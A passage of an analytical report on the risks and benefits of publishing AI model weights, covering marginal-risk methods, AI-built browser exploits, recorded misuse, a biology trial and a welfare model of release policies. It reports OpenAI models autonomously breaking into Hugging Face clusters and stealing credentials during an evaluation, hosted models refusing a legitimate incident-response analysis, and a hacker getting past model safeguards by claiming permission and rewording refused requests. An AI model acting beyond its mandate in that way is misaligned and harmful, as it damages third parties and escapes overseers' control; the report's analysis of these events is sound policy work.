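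Comparisons between countries are also difficult because a model made in one country may be used in another. Downloads of Qwen count as Chinese even if most come from American companies, and the location of a download may only be that of a data centre. Rio's city model would hardly register in such a count, since a model for an entire city can be built from a single download of Qwen. Meinhardt and colleagues urge policymakers to look in detail at how people deploy these models.

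## Misuse, defence and benefit observed in use

The harm or good done by publishing a model's weights is the difference from what would have happened without the release. A fraudster who writes phishing emails with a downloaded model could probably have written them with a hosted one, and a clinic that summarises its records with a model on its own server might otherwise have bought a service to do it. Even a complete list of everyone who runs open-weight models therefore wouldn't show how much harm or good the release had caused.

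### Marginal risk in six steps

For harm, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call this difference marginal risk: the risk that an open model adds beyond closed models and older tools such as web search. They set out six steps for assessing it and worked through the example of software that finds security flaws automatically. Their answers date from February 2024:

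1. Identify the threat, including the attackers and their resources. In this case individuals, small groups or states look for flaws in software.
2. Describe the existing risk. Attackers already had good tools for the job, and they need only one usable flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them.
3. Describe the existing defences. Defenders can run the same tools first, pay outsiders to report flaws, and build protection in layers so that one flaw isn't enough.
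4. Look for evidence that open models add risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no malicious user who had succeeded in automating the search with one.
5. Ask how easily defenders can respond. Language models had already made some automatic testing tools more thorough.
6. State the assumptions. The main one was that defenders would keep better access than attackers to the best tools, and would invest in using them.

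They concluded that the marginal risk was low. Following the same steps, they reached the opposite conclusion for sexualised images of real people made without their consent. Users could fine-tune open image generators to depict a particular person, many of the models ran on a phone or laptop, and people had already made vast numbers of such images. This harm from published weights is well documented, but it came from image generators, not the language models in the lag estimates.

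Several of the 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing them. But the steps are just as useful to someone arguing for restriction. Kapoor and colleagues applied them to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. More than two years later, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still criticised most evaluations for not systematically comparing a model with the tools and closed models that people already have.

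### Firefox fixes turned into exploits

The answer at step 4 has changed, at least in the laboratory. Mozilla develops its Firefox browser in public, so a security fix can appear in the published code before users receive the update. Anyone who works out what the fix repairs may be able to attack users who don't have it yet.

Epoch AI reported on 29 October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn public security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for about $1,000 each. According to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, the researchers told the model which version to attack and gave it the public code changes made since that version came out. The model then had to pick out the security fixes and build an exploit that could read any file on a user's computer once the user opened a web page. It succeeded against all six versions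 released between 17 September and 26 October, taking 12 to 48 hours for each.

Mozilla explains in *The zero-days are numbered* that it never expected to eliminate exploits. It wanted to make them so expensive that only attackers with practically unlimited budgets could afford them, and even those attackers would hesitate to use one on an ordinary target. At $1,000 each, exploits are cheap enough for a small criminal group to buy several. The release schedule also leaves users exposed. Six releases in under six weeks is about one a week, so if a fix appears early in that week, an attacker who takes two days to build an exploit can still have most of the week to use it.

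The model succeeded six times out of six, but it could choose the most promising fix in each release, so the result isn't a success rate per flaw. All six exploits also relied on the same unpublished flaw, which the model rediscovered each time and used to escape the browser's sandbox, the layer that isolates web pages from the rest of the computer. Without that flaw, the published fixes wouldn't have been enough, though finding an unknown flaw in a major browser is harder than reading a fix. Mozilla closed the sandbox flaw on 27 October, after the researchers reported it. The researchers also spent about $100,000 trying to do the same to Chrome, and failed.

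Closed models had reached a similar level by early June. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox fixes, and it built working exploits from eight of them. Anthropic's public models also built some when the company switched off their safeguards. GLM-5.3 made this ability available to people without Anthropic's approval, and with no filter to get past. How much difference that makes depends on how often a determined attacker could have got the same work from a public closed model with its safeguards on, which is much harder to measure.

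Many organisations were exposed long before any of these tests. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that most cyberattacks already use known flaws that companies haven't fixed yet, partly because security teams have to test updates and schedule downtime. Digital Today reports that attackers used a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after its disclosure, and one in another program, Marimo, in under ten hours. For a company that takes weeks to install updates, an exploit that arrives in 12 hours instead of 20 makes little difference. The larger change may be in how many flaws attackers can use, since Anthropic says a shortage of skilled people used to slow the step from fix to exploit more than any other.

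Software makers can take some fairly simple steps in response. According to iXBT, Epoch AI advises them to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, and to avoid fixing several flaws at once if an attacker could combine them. Mozilla can do this for Firefox, but it doesn't help a hospital whose equipment can't easily be updated.

### Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3

Anthropic's September report on GLM-5.3 placed the model close to Mythos Preview at building exploits and also covered work outside benchmarks. Kumari describes a session in which GLM-5.3, working with human researchers, found several previously unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that read files from a computer. Researchers also used the model to find exploitable flaws in wireless and graphics drivers.

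In another test, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built an exploit from two known flaws, one of them recently disclosed in Chrome. This took 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of the model's work, and cost $20.40. Epoch AI spent about 5,000 times as much on Chrome and failed, probably because Anthropic told GLM-5.3-Flash which flaws to use. Such an exploit threatens people who haven't updated, whereas Epoch AI was trying to break into versions that users had just received.

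Anthropic also made an altered copy of GLM-5.3 that refused less and still did most ordinary tasks. This is consistent with the earlier research on removing refusals.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its choice of examples deserves some suspicion. The central claim, that this open-weight model can build serious browser exploits, is more credible because Epoch AI, which doesn't sell a rival model, reached much the same result.

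### Recorded attacks

None of these exploits harmed anyone. The better-documented cases of real misuse involve closed models. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports an operation that the company detected in mid-September of that year. A later Anthropic study covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Its threat intelligence team has also reported cases in surveillance and conventional weapons development. Anthropic says the open-weight models it tested on similar tasks were behind the frontier but often still good enough to be a concern.

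There is more discussion of misusing open-weight models than recorded harm from them. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), a consultant at the security firm GuidePoint said that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could jailbreak GLM-5.2. In August, Axios also mentioned an attack on Taiwan's government that used "open-source AI agents". But open-source agent software can run on a closed model, so it is unclear from this description whether the attackers used an open-weight model.

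This record doesn't show that criminals prefer closed models. It mostly covers hosted models because the companies that host them compiled most of it. Z.ai can't count misuse of private copies of GLM-5.2 the way Anthropic can count accounts that misuse its models.

An attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how much investigators can depend on a model's host to identify the model behind an attack. An AI agent system broke into several of the company's internal clusters over a weekend and stole credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company had a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack but still didn't know which model had been used, or even whether it was open-weight. Five days after that disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that the attack had happened during an evaluation of its own models. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals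 about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) identifies them as GPT-5.6 Sol and a second, more capable model. If the attack had used a private copy of GLM-5.2, no developer could have checked its records and reported that its model was responsible.

OpenAI's models did real damage when they attacked Hugging Face, though nobody had told them to, and keeping their weights private didn't prevent it. The incident belongs at step 2, as part of the risk that exists whether or not developers publish weights. For step 5, it is mildly encouraging. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes the attacker's speed and independence as new but its techniques as familiar, and recommends established defences such as short-lived credentials, tight limits on account permissions, and isolation for anything that executes code.

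### Defending with an open-weight model

Hugging Face's response to the attack is the best-documented case of a benefit from open weights. To reconstruct what the intruder had done, Hugging Face first sent the logs to leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. The company reported that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that the attacker's data, including the stolen credentials, stayed on its systems.

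Few claims about the benefits of AI have evidence like this, from a real emergency in which the company had tried the alternative first. Hugging Face has an interest in the story, since its business depends on people sharing open models, and Fortune (2026) notes that it didn't name the American model that failed it. But Hugging Face also wrote that the episode was no argument against safeguards on hosted models, and its practical advice was only to choose a capable model that you can run yourself and have it ready before you need it.

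Part of the benefit doesn't require open weights. A provider could approve incident responders in advance and relax the filters for them. Hugging Face would then have got its analysis, but it would still have had to send live credentials to another company during a break-in. A small firm without a security team might also find it hard to get approved, although running a model of GLM-5.2's size isn't easy for it either.

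Defenders can also use models to find flaws before attackers do, and the strongest evidence of this comes from a restricted model. Willison (2026) quotes Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, who said in April that Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities found with an early version of Mythos Preview. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports a bigger claim by Z.ai for its own model, with 2,436 vulnerabilities listed in 269 open-source projects, including parts of Linux. Only 53 of these, about 2%, were public at the launch because Z.ai was still notifying the projects, according to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. Outsiders could therefore check very little of Z.ai's claim.

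Z.ai made the 2,436 findings about two weeks before it planned to publish the weights, so it could have found the same flaws while keeping the weights private. Publication lets other defenders search code that they wouldn't show to Z.ai or Anthropic, but the findings don't measure that benefit.

Firefox also provides a test of the assumption at step 6. Mozilla was among the few organisations with early access to Mythos Preview, so it had the kind of preparation window that AISI wants to measure, and it evidently used the time well. Six months later, an open-weight model still found a way out of Firefox's sandbox. Mozilla may have introduced that flaw after April, in which case the earlier search couldn't have caught it. Either way, one round of early access didn't keep the browser safe for long, and most software hasn't had even one.

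### Research, price and privacy

Some safety research is impossible without weights. Kapoor and colleagues mention work on how models function internally. They add that a closed developer's safeguards can obstruct a study, and that retiring an old model can prevent anyone from repeating one. The *Deep Ignorance* experiments also needed weights, because no ordinary customer of a closed model could have retrained it so extensively. Those models were small, though, so the experiments don't show that researchers need the weights of the strongest systems. The researchers also needed to control the training data, which weights alone don't allow.

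The price advantage is easier to quantify. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* cites two 2025 studies in which open-weight models cost 70 to 90% less than closed ones of equivalent intelligence. Lower prices save money for customers who would otherwise have paid for a closed model, and give access to people who would otherwise have gone without AI. They help attackers for the same reasons, as the $20.40 exploit suggests.

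Private hosting matters most when data can't leave the organisation. Kapoor and colleagues give healthcare and finance as examples, and Hugging Face's stolen credentials were another. Nobody is well placed to count such cases, because outsiders can't see how private copies are used, whether for harm or benefit.

### A laboratory trial in biology

Unlike the cyber evidence, the biology evidence includes a direct comparison with people who had no AI. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either language models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked through harmless tasks that together resemble the procedure for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked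 in a fully equipped laboratory without a teacher.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was the trial's main measure. So few people finished in either group that the result doesn't rule out a benefit from AI. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have missed the effect about two times in three. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40% with AI and 19% without it, so the work was far harder for beginners than expected.

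The trial showed signs of a modest benefit from AI. In cell culture, one of the core tasks, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical one by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.6. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

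The trial doesn't contradict AISI's finding that a frontier model greatly improved novices' odds of writing a feasible virus protocol. The hard part for a beginner may be the lab work, which involves handling cells and noticing when something looks wrong.

The trial used only closed models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. Its result is still relevant to open-weight models because one of the models was o3, and in OpenAI's own tests the misuse-tuned version of gpt-oss performed roughly as well as o3 in biology. An open-weight model of that strength probably wouldn't have given many beginners a virologist's skills within eight weeks in 2025. The trial can't support the same conclusion about the much stronger models of late 2026, or about trained biologists, who can tell a good answer from a bad one. Participants had only four hours of training in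 using AI, and 40% of those with access to the models never showed them a picture of their work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

### What bond prices might reveal

Nobody can observe most uses of open weights, so Björkegren, of Columbia University, looked for their expected effects in financial markets. His paper, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, covers 23 open and 24 closed model releases from late 2022 to 2025. It measures how yields on US government bonds, the interest rates they pay at their market price, moved from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after it.

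Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 around open ones. The difference between the two is the firmest result. The statistical evidence for the fall is also fairly strong, but the evidence for the rise is borderline (*p* = 0.04 to 0.08), and in some checks the rise was hard to distinguish from the existing trend.

The rise has several possible explanations besides confidence in open models. In theory, people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer higher interest. But people who think humanity may not survive also have less reason to save, and Björkegren points out that the data can't be used to distinguish the two. Companies might also borrow more to build on a model they can run themselves. Bonds that protect investors against inflation moved less, which suggests that part of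 the rise reflected expected inflation. All these explanations assume that other economic news didn't coincide with the releases, which is a strong assumption for 47 events with overlapping windows. Björkegren also left out Moonshot and Z.ai, the two companies behind every open-weight record on Epoch AI's index in the first seven months of 2026.

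## From a lag in months to a release decision

People on both sides of the release debate cite the lag between open-weight and closed models. In July 2026 AISI put open-weight models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Supporters of withholding weights can argue that defenders have only a few months to prepare and that no one should shorten that time, while supporters of publishing them can argue that attackers will have an equivalent model in a few months whatever any one developer does. Both sides accept the estimate but disagree about what happens during those months and who has to wait.

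### Time to prepare

AISI treats the lag as preparation time. Defenders with access to a closed model use it to find and fix weaknesses, so that fewer are left by the time an open-weight model gives attackers the same capability.

How much the wait is worth depends on how fast defenders work. As an illustration with an invented speed, suppose they fix what remains at a continuous rate of 0.2 a month. That is a pace of 20% a month at every instant, but because the remainder shrinks as they work, they remove about 18% of it in each full month. After *t* months,

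share protected = 1 − e^(−0.2*t*)

| Preparation window | Share protected | Share still exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 55% | 45% |
| 7 months | 75% | 25% |
| 10 months | 86% | 14% |

AISI currently estimates the lag at four to seven months, and for most of 2025 the top of its range was ten. Cutting the window from ten months to four more than triples the share still exposed.

The calculation assumes that work starts on the first day. If defenders first spend two months arranging access and testing patches, they protect 33% in a four-month window. An organisation that works at a quarter of the speed protects 18% in four months and 39% in ten.

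AISI concludes from the lag that defenders should hurry, not that developers should withhold weights, and it says open models have real benefits. The lag is a reason to restrict models first only if restriction keeps attackers from using them while the lag lasts.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a case where no preparation window protected the victims, because the attacker used closed models. OALABS Research, a security research group, obtained the working files of a lone hacker in Addis Ababa who had used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. He told the models that he had permission to test the systems. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he got what he wanted by rewording the request.

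Those models were on general sale, though, and he couldn't have just opened an account for Mythos Preview. The preparation argument is therefore fairly strong for a model that only vetted defenders can use and much weaker for one that anyone can buy access to. But vetting also makes every defender outside the chosen group wait along with the attackers.

### If somebody else will publish it anyway

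The argument against withholding starts from the same few months:

- Another developer will soon publish a model that can do the same things.
- It will do so whatever this developer decides.
- In the meantime, withholding costs honest users and the developer's own country something.

If all of that is true, withholding a model gains only a short delay and has serious drawbacks. Uren calls the attempt to keep dangerous models from bad actors an unwinnable battle, and wants governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as strong as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. A week after Kimi K3's launch, Semafor similarly argued that enforcing a ban on Chinese open models would be futile, even if a ban might sound ideal. *When guardrails go wrong* also argues that American companies only make themselves less competitive when they limit their models on tasks that Chinese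 models handle.

The weakest step is the claim that the other model can do the same things, because people usually base it on a general index. *Beyond the Binary* gives an example from 2025. Anthropic had flagged Claude Opus 4 as potentially high-risk for helping with chemical, biological and similar weapons, and DeepSeek then published an update of R1 that outscored Opus 4 on a general index. That score can't show whether R1 was just as dangerous or was better at mathematics and worse at biology. Semafor itself judged Kimi K3 "meh", particularly at finding security flaws. If that is right, companies that held back stronger cyber models gained more time than K3's benchmark scores suggested.

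For the leading open-weight developer, the relevant gap is its lead over the next open-weight developer, which none of the published lag estimates measures. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 64 days after the closed model it matched on the Progress Index. But if Moonshot had kept the weights, the public would have had to wait for another company to publish a model as good. By 3 December, 29 days after the release, no other open-weight model had passed K3.1 Pro's score. Moonshot's decision therefore changed what people could download for at least those 29 days.

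Developers' decisions also affect one another. Rivals can learn from a published model or distil a hosted one, so withholding a model may slow them down as well. And if every company assumes the rest will publish anyway, they can all end up publishing models that each would have preferred nobody to publish.

Uren has a good reply to part of this. He argues that routine hacking no longer needs a frontier model, and that the hacker in Addis Ababa could now get the same automation by running Qwen 3.6 on his own machine. Withholding the newest model therefore does little to prevent that sort of crime, however long the lag. It can still help against attacks that only the strongest models can manage, such as building new browser exploits. A single figure in months doesn't show which harms withholding a model could reduce.

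### Small steps from a rising baseline

The case for open release is simpler when a developer's model is no better than the best one already available for download. Attackers can get an equally good model today, so releasing the new one adds almost no risk. OpenAI reasoned partly this way before it released gpt-oss.

The standard objection to judging each open-weight release against the one before is that many small increases in risk add up. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this practice a slippery slope. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns of a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which the total risk keeps rising undetected.

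The open-weight records on Epoch AI's index show how this could happen. Nine models set a record between January 2025 and July 2026. Seven of the eight increases were smaller than 3 points, well within the uncertainty of a single score (Kimi K2.5's interval was 10 points wide). A reviewer who compared each model only with the previous record would have found no clear increase seven times out of eight. Over the whole period, though, the record rose 17.6 points. At Epoch's rough rate of 5 points per doubling of task length, that means tasks more than eleven times as long. The index measures general ability, not danger, but dangerous capabilities could also grow through small steps like these.

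One remedy is to compare with a fixed date. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the most dangerous models already available. It finds that developers don't consistently specify which baseline they use, and says they should.

A developer needs to compare a new model with a fixed baseline to see how dangerous things have become, and with the models already available to see what its own decision would change. If thousands of people already have Kimi K3 on their servers, blocking an equally capable model won't make anyone safer. But a large increase in danger since the baseline is a reason to strengthen defences and to refuse to release the next substantially more capable model.

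A model can add harm even if it is no more capable than earlier ones. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* examines a related practice, company policies that allow weaker safeguards once a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. Companies can misjudge how capable or how well protected the competitor's model is. Accidents, such as bad health advice, also become more common as the number of users grows, so another flawed model can harm more people. And one careless company could lead many others to weaken their safeguards at once.

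*Marginal risk is BS* makes the objection a moral one. It argues that if a biology laboratory is so sloppy that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, the existence of another equally sloppy laboratory doesn't make this acceptable. That is true, but together the two laboratories have a nearly 2% chance each month of starting a pandemic, so the second one's marginal risk is almost 1%. The risks of two equally capable open-weight models don't add up this way if an attacker needs only one of them, so the analogy fits accidents much better than deliberate misuse.

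Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that OpenAI judged gpt-oss itself, against a standard that keeps changing, under its own internal rules and without outside oversight.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, is designed to use both kinds of comparison. It calls for outside audits and the most intensive testing if a model exceeds the closed frontier, standard tests if it equals the frontier, and only light checks if it is well below. On its own this rule would be risky, because the frontier moves. GLM-5.3 was close to Mythos Preview at building exploits, and a model of that strength will count as "well below the frontier" once closed models have improved enough, even though it will be just as able to break into a browser. But the framework also sets fixed red lines that suspend a release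 if crossed, and calls for periodic reviews of whether accumulated gains warrant a different threshold. These provisions are the main protection against risk that builds up through small gains. Because Z.ai sells access to the models that the rules would cover, someone outside the company needs to judge whether a model has crossed a red line.

### Who holds the capability

Withholding a model also leaves its developer with power over everyone else. The company chooses the customers, sets the price and can end the service, and its government can put pressure on it. Some people therefore favour publication as a check on this power, because no company or state can cut off people who already hold copies. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) cites a 2023 review by Seger and colleagues that lists benefits of publication, including outside oversight and decentralised deployment, alongside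 the risks of misuse and loss of control. Z.ai and Concordia AI add the benefits of more competition, access for developing countries, and a say in AI governance for people outside the leading companies.

If open-weight models are four months behind, the leading companies have a four-month head start, but the lag doesn't show what they do with it or who could stop them.

*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* argues that open weights would probably reduce the chance that AI systems seize power, or that people use AI to seize it, because they help outsiders do safety research and make the public more aware of what AI can do. This claim applies only to a particular level of capability, and the post acknowledges that open weights could also raise the same risks by helping outsiders build stronger systems.

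The strongest objection is that publishing a model's weights spreads power very unevenly. Commey notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerator chips to run Kimi K3, so a small hospital may have the right to download a model it can't run, and will depend on a cloud company instead of an AI company. Defenders of open weights can reply that the hospital can change hosts without losing the model. The argument for open weights is therefore persuasive about keeping access to a model that people already rely on, but less persuasive about sharing power at the frontier.

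Companies' own preferences are a poor guide to whether a model should be released openly. According to Commey, a developer that earns money from exclusive access may restrict a model more than the public interest requires. Another may publish a model too readily because it gains market share while other people are harmed by misuse.

### Ransomware crews and hospitals

Both the preparation argument and the case for publication assume that defenders can make good use of what they get, which is time in the first case and tools in the second. The Next Web reports that Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, and Henry Papadatos of SaferAI disagree about this. Delangue, whose company had used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in, says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos thinks that is overstated, saying that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware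 crew does.

Delangue's argument depends on defences being easy to copy. If one team works out how to block an attack and shares the method, everyone benefits, so it is better for more people to have capable tools. But attackers can copy tools just as easily, and a defence protects a system only after someone installs it. Zhang adds that today's AI tools are too unreliable for defenders to fully trust them in the systems attackers most want to reach. He cites an early poll of experts as a sign of growing agreement that the balance may favour attackers, at least in the short term.

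Both men can be right about different software. A browser that updates itself can deliver one team's fix to most of its users within days, but a hospital scanner may have to wait much longer for a fix. In the illustration's slower case, where patching runs at a quarter of the original speed, about 70% of the weaknesses are still open after seven months.

That counts against publication, but it also counts against a short delay. If hospitals need years, most of them won't have done much after four or seven months. Papadatos's point supports keeping dangerous capabilities restricted for a long time, or spending money to make hospitals faster.

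### A model of who gets delayed

Commey combines most of these arguments in one calculation. His paper is a single-author preprint from July 2026, with later revisions, and he used AI tools to develop both the text and the code. The calculation's inputs are illustrative assumptions, not estimates.

A developer has a finished model that is useful for both attack and defence. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for a substitute if they can't get it: they can steal weights, distil a hosted model, buy access through a middleman or use a foreign model. Opportunistic attackers do none of this and act only when access is easy. Defenders are many separate organisations and volunteers who maintain software. A planner who cares about everyone's welfare compares four policies:

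- controlled access through the developer;
- a defender-first window, in which selected defenders get the model now and the public gets the weights later;
- immediate open weights with safeguards trained in;
- immediate open weights with minimal restrictions.

Under controlled access, each group finds an adequate substitute at a random moment, with a constant rate *λ* per year. The average wait is 1/*λ*. Commey's starting values are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries, or just over a year, and 0.70 for defenders, or about 17 months. The chance that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−*λt*). Publication gives everybody the model at once, so what it adds for a group by that date is

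gain from release = *q* × e^(−*λt*)

where *q* is how useful the model is to that group. If it is equally useful to all of them (*q* = 1), then at a horizon of one year publication adds 0.39 for sophisticated adversaries, 0.50 for defenders and nearly 1 for opportunistic attackers, who would hardly ever have found a substitute. Withholding thus delays defenders more than it delays spies, and it delays casual criminals most of all. If the model is much more useful for attack than for defence, adversaries can gain more from publication than defenders do, even though they find substitutes faster.

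To rank the policies, Commey adds up benefits minus harms over time, counts later years for less, and subtracts a one-time cost for losses that nobody can reverse:

welfare = total discounted (benefits − harms) − irreversible loss

Harm falls as defenders cover a wider range of programs, languages and organisations. This defensive reach is set at 0.18 under controlled access, 0.48 during a defender-first window and 1 after publication. The irreversible loss starts at zero for controlled access, 0.38 for safeguarded weights and 0.52 for minimally restricted weights.

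In a simplified version of the decision, publication can become a better choice than control if adversaries find substitutes fast enough. Control achieves less the faster they find them, but their speed doesn't matter after publication because they already have the model. However, the same choice may be better at every speed. This is true of control if casual misuse or irreversible loss is great enough, and of publication if the benefits of openness are large enough.

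The full version compares all four policies.

| Policy | When it comes out best |
|---|---|
| Minimally restricted weights | Casual misuse is very low, so safeguards mainly get in honest users' way |
| Safeguarded weights | Misuse is moderate, especially if adversaries find substitutes fast and many defenders contribute |
| Defender-first window | Misuse is higher, but wide defensive access is still valuable enough to justify eventual release |
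| Controlled access | Misuse is severe and adversaries are slow to find substitutes |

At Commey's starting values, the defender-first window gives the highest welfare (−1.067), narrowly ahead of safeguarded weights (−1.112) and further ahead of controlled access (−1.459). The best window lasts 1.72 years, but he warns against reading this length as a recommendation because it is close to the two-year maximum he allowed.

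The model also corrects the preparation-window illustration, which ignored adversaries who find a substitute before the window closes. If defenders deploy protection at a rate *μ* per year and the window lasts *τ* years, the chance that protection is in place before both the adversary and the public have the capability is

*μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

Here *λ* is the adversaries' rate. The illustration's rate of 0.2 a month is 2.4 a year, almost the same as Commey's starting value of 2.5. Adding his adversaries to the simple calculation lowers the results for windows of 4, 7 and 10 months from 55%, 75% and 86% to 48%, 61% and 67%. Even an endless window would give only 72%, because adversaries are sometimes first.

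### What drives the model's answer

Commey ran the model on 2,048 combinations of values for 13 inputs. Safeguarded weights were the best option in 44% of them, the defender-first window in 31%, controlled access in 18% and minimally restricted weights in 7%. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose for the inputs, so they aren't probabilities that each option is right. Controlled access was best in 8% of combinations with narrower ranges and 32% with wider ones.

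The speed at which adversaries find substitutes is the input closest to a lag, but the amount of casual misuse a release would enable and the assumed benefits of openness both affected the results more. Controlled access's share of wins fell from 25% in the slowest quarter of the range for substitution speed to 13% in the fastest. Its share rose from under 3% in the lowest quarter for casual misuse to 38% in the highest, and fell from nearly 32% to under 7% as the assumed benefits of openness grew.

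Commey calls the ranking of those benefits his most consequential structural assumption. More open policies always start with larger benefits, and the tests change only the size of that advantage.

Commey's assumption that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently is also doubtful. If the most likely substitute is another company's open-weight model, both groups can download it on the same day. The adversaries' advantage then comes only from theft, distillation and similar means, and from using the open model sooner. Commey acknowledges that his own model leaves out events that give both groups a substitute at once.

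The model may also overstate how effective safeguards are. It starts by assuming that trained-in refusals deter 62% of casual misuse, because casual attackers don't remove them. But Z.ai and Concordia AI point out that a skilled team can strip the refusals once and publish the result for everyone else to use. The easier such copies are to find, the smaller the difference between safeguarded weights and minimally restricted ones.

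The starting values also let everyone use a published AI model immediately. When Commey added delays and kept the other starting values, immediate safeguarded release did better than the defender-first window only if defenders started using the AI model sooner than sophisticated adversaries did. Delangue and Papadatos disagree about whether defenders would be faster, which can't be determined from Commey's model.

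Commey lists six inputs that nobody has measured, including how long each side needs to find a substitute, how much harm comes from people who could cause it only with an easy download, and how long defenders take to turn access into working protection. He treats the lag in release dates as separate from all six.

### Between publishing and withholding

Most of these arguments concern a choice between two extremes, but developers have other options. *Beyond the Binary* proposes that openness should depend on demonstrated safety. Under this proposal, most models could stay openly available. If a frontier model crosses a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, its developer could let only credentialed researchers download the weights, much as the UK Biobank screens applicants for its medical data. The developer could also offer a sandbox where researchers use the model without downloading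 the weights. If no option is safe enough, the developer shouldn't release the model at all.

*Beyond the Binary* gives no numbers for these tiers. The last column below lists a suggested measurement for each, based on the paper's conditions, Commey's missing inputs and the framework from Z.ai and Concordia AI.

| Option | What outsiders get | Measurement needed as a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | The weights | A copy tuned for misuse stays below a fixed danger level, judged against a fixed date as well as the latest models |
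| Verified access | Weights for approved researchers | The tuned copy crosses that level, the research needs weights, and audits show that recipients can keep them secure |
| Sandbox | Use of the model without the weights | Recipients can't secure the weights, but tests show that useful work gets through the host's controls and dangerous work doesn't |
| No release | Nothing | Attackers still get dangerous help in tests of the sandbox, and the expected harm exceeds what defences can absorb |

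Under the framework, the threshold for "too dangerous to release" should be lower for open weights than for a hosted model, because the developer can't add protections later. The threshold should also depend on how well defended society is at the time, so a model that is too dangerous to publish one year could be acceptable the next. Verified access can become an open release if a single careless recipient lets the weights leak.

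A developer that plans to eventually publish its model needs a condition for ending the delay. Commey would tie that condition to milestones such as tested patches and the number of systems protected, and would reconsider the decision if a foreign developer published comparable weights or the cost of running models fell sharply. Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 partly fit this approach. According to the framework, vetted security partners tested the model first, access then widened, and Z.ai released the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete. But Axios reported on the day of the announcement that the delay would last two weeks, so Z.ai had chosen the length before it had the results. At the speed in the illustration, two weeks is enough to protect about 9% of what was exposed.

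## How governments and companies have used the figures

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, published a report setting out the US government's position on open weights. President Biden had requested the report in an executive order the previous October. NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions permanently. It proposed that the government collect and evaluate evidence of risk, and act if that evidence became strong enough. NTIA did not specify a lag, test score or amount of computing power that would justify action.

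The timing shows that NTIA's decision depended little on open models lagging behind closed ones. Meta had released Llama 3.1 405B a week earlier, and on Epoch AI's later index that model matched the best closed models. NTIA was weighing marginal risk, and an open model can match the frontier without adding much risk if frontier models aren't very dangerous.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but his AI Action Plan, published that July, was even more favorable to open weights. It left the choice between open and closed release to developers and told agencies to support open models, partly because they might become global standards and the White House wanted those standards to be American. The plan again included no figure that would trigger a reversal of the policy.

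The plan did create a use for measurements. One of its directives led to CAISI's first report on DeepSeek, in September 2025, according to MLex's *DeepSeek models bring security, censorship risks, US CAISI analysis finds* (2025). NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, announced that DeepSeek's models lagged American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, concluded that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The lag in performance is a reason to buy a different model, but the claim of danger depends on the report's separate findings on security.

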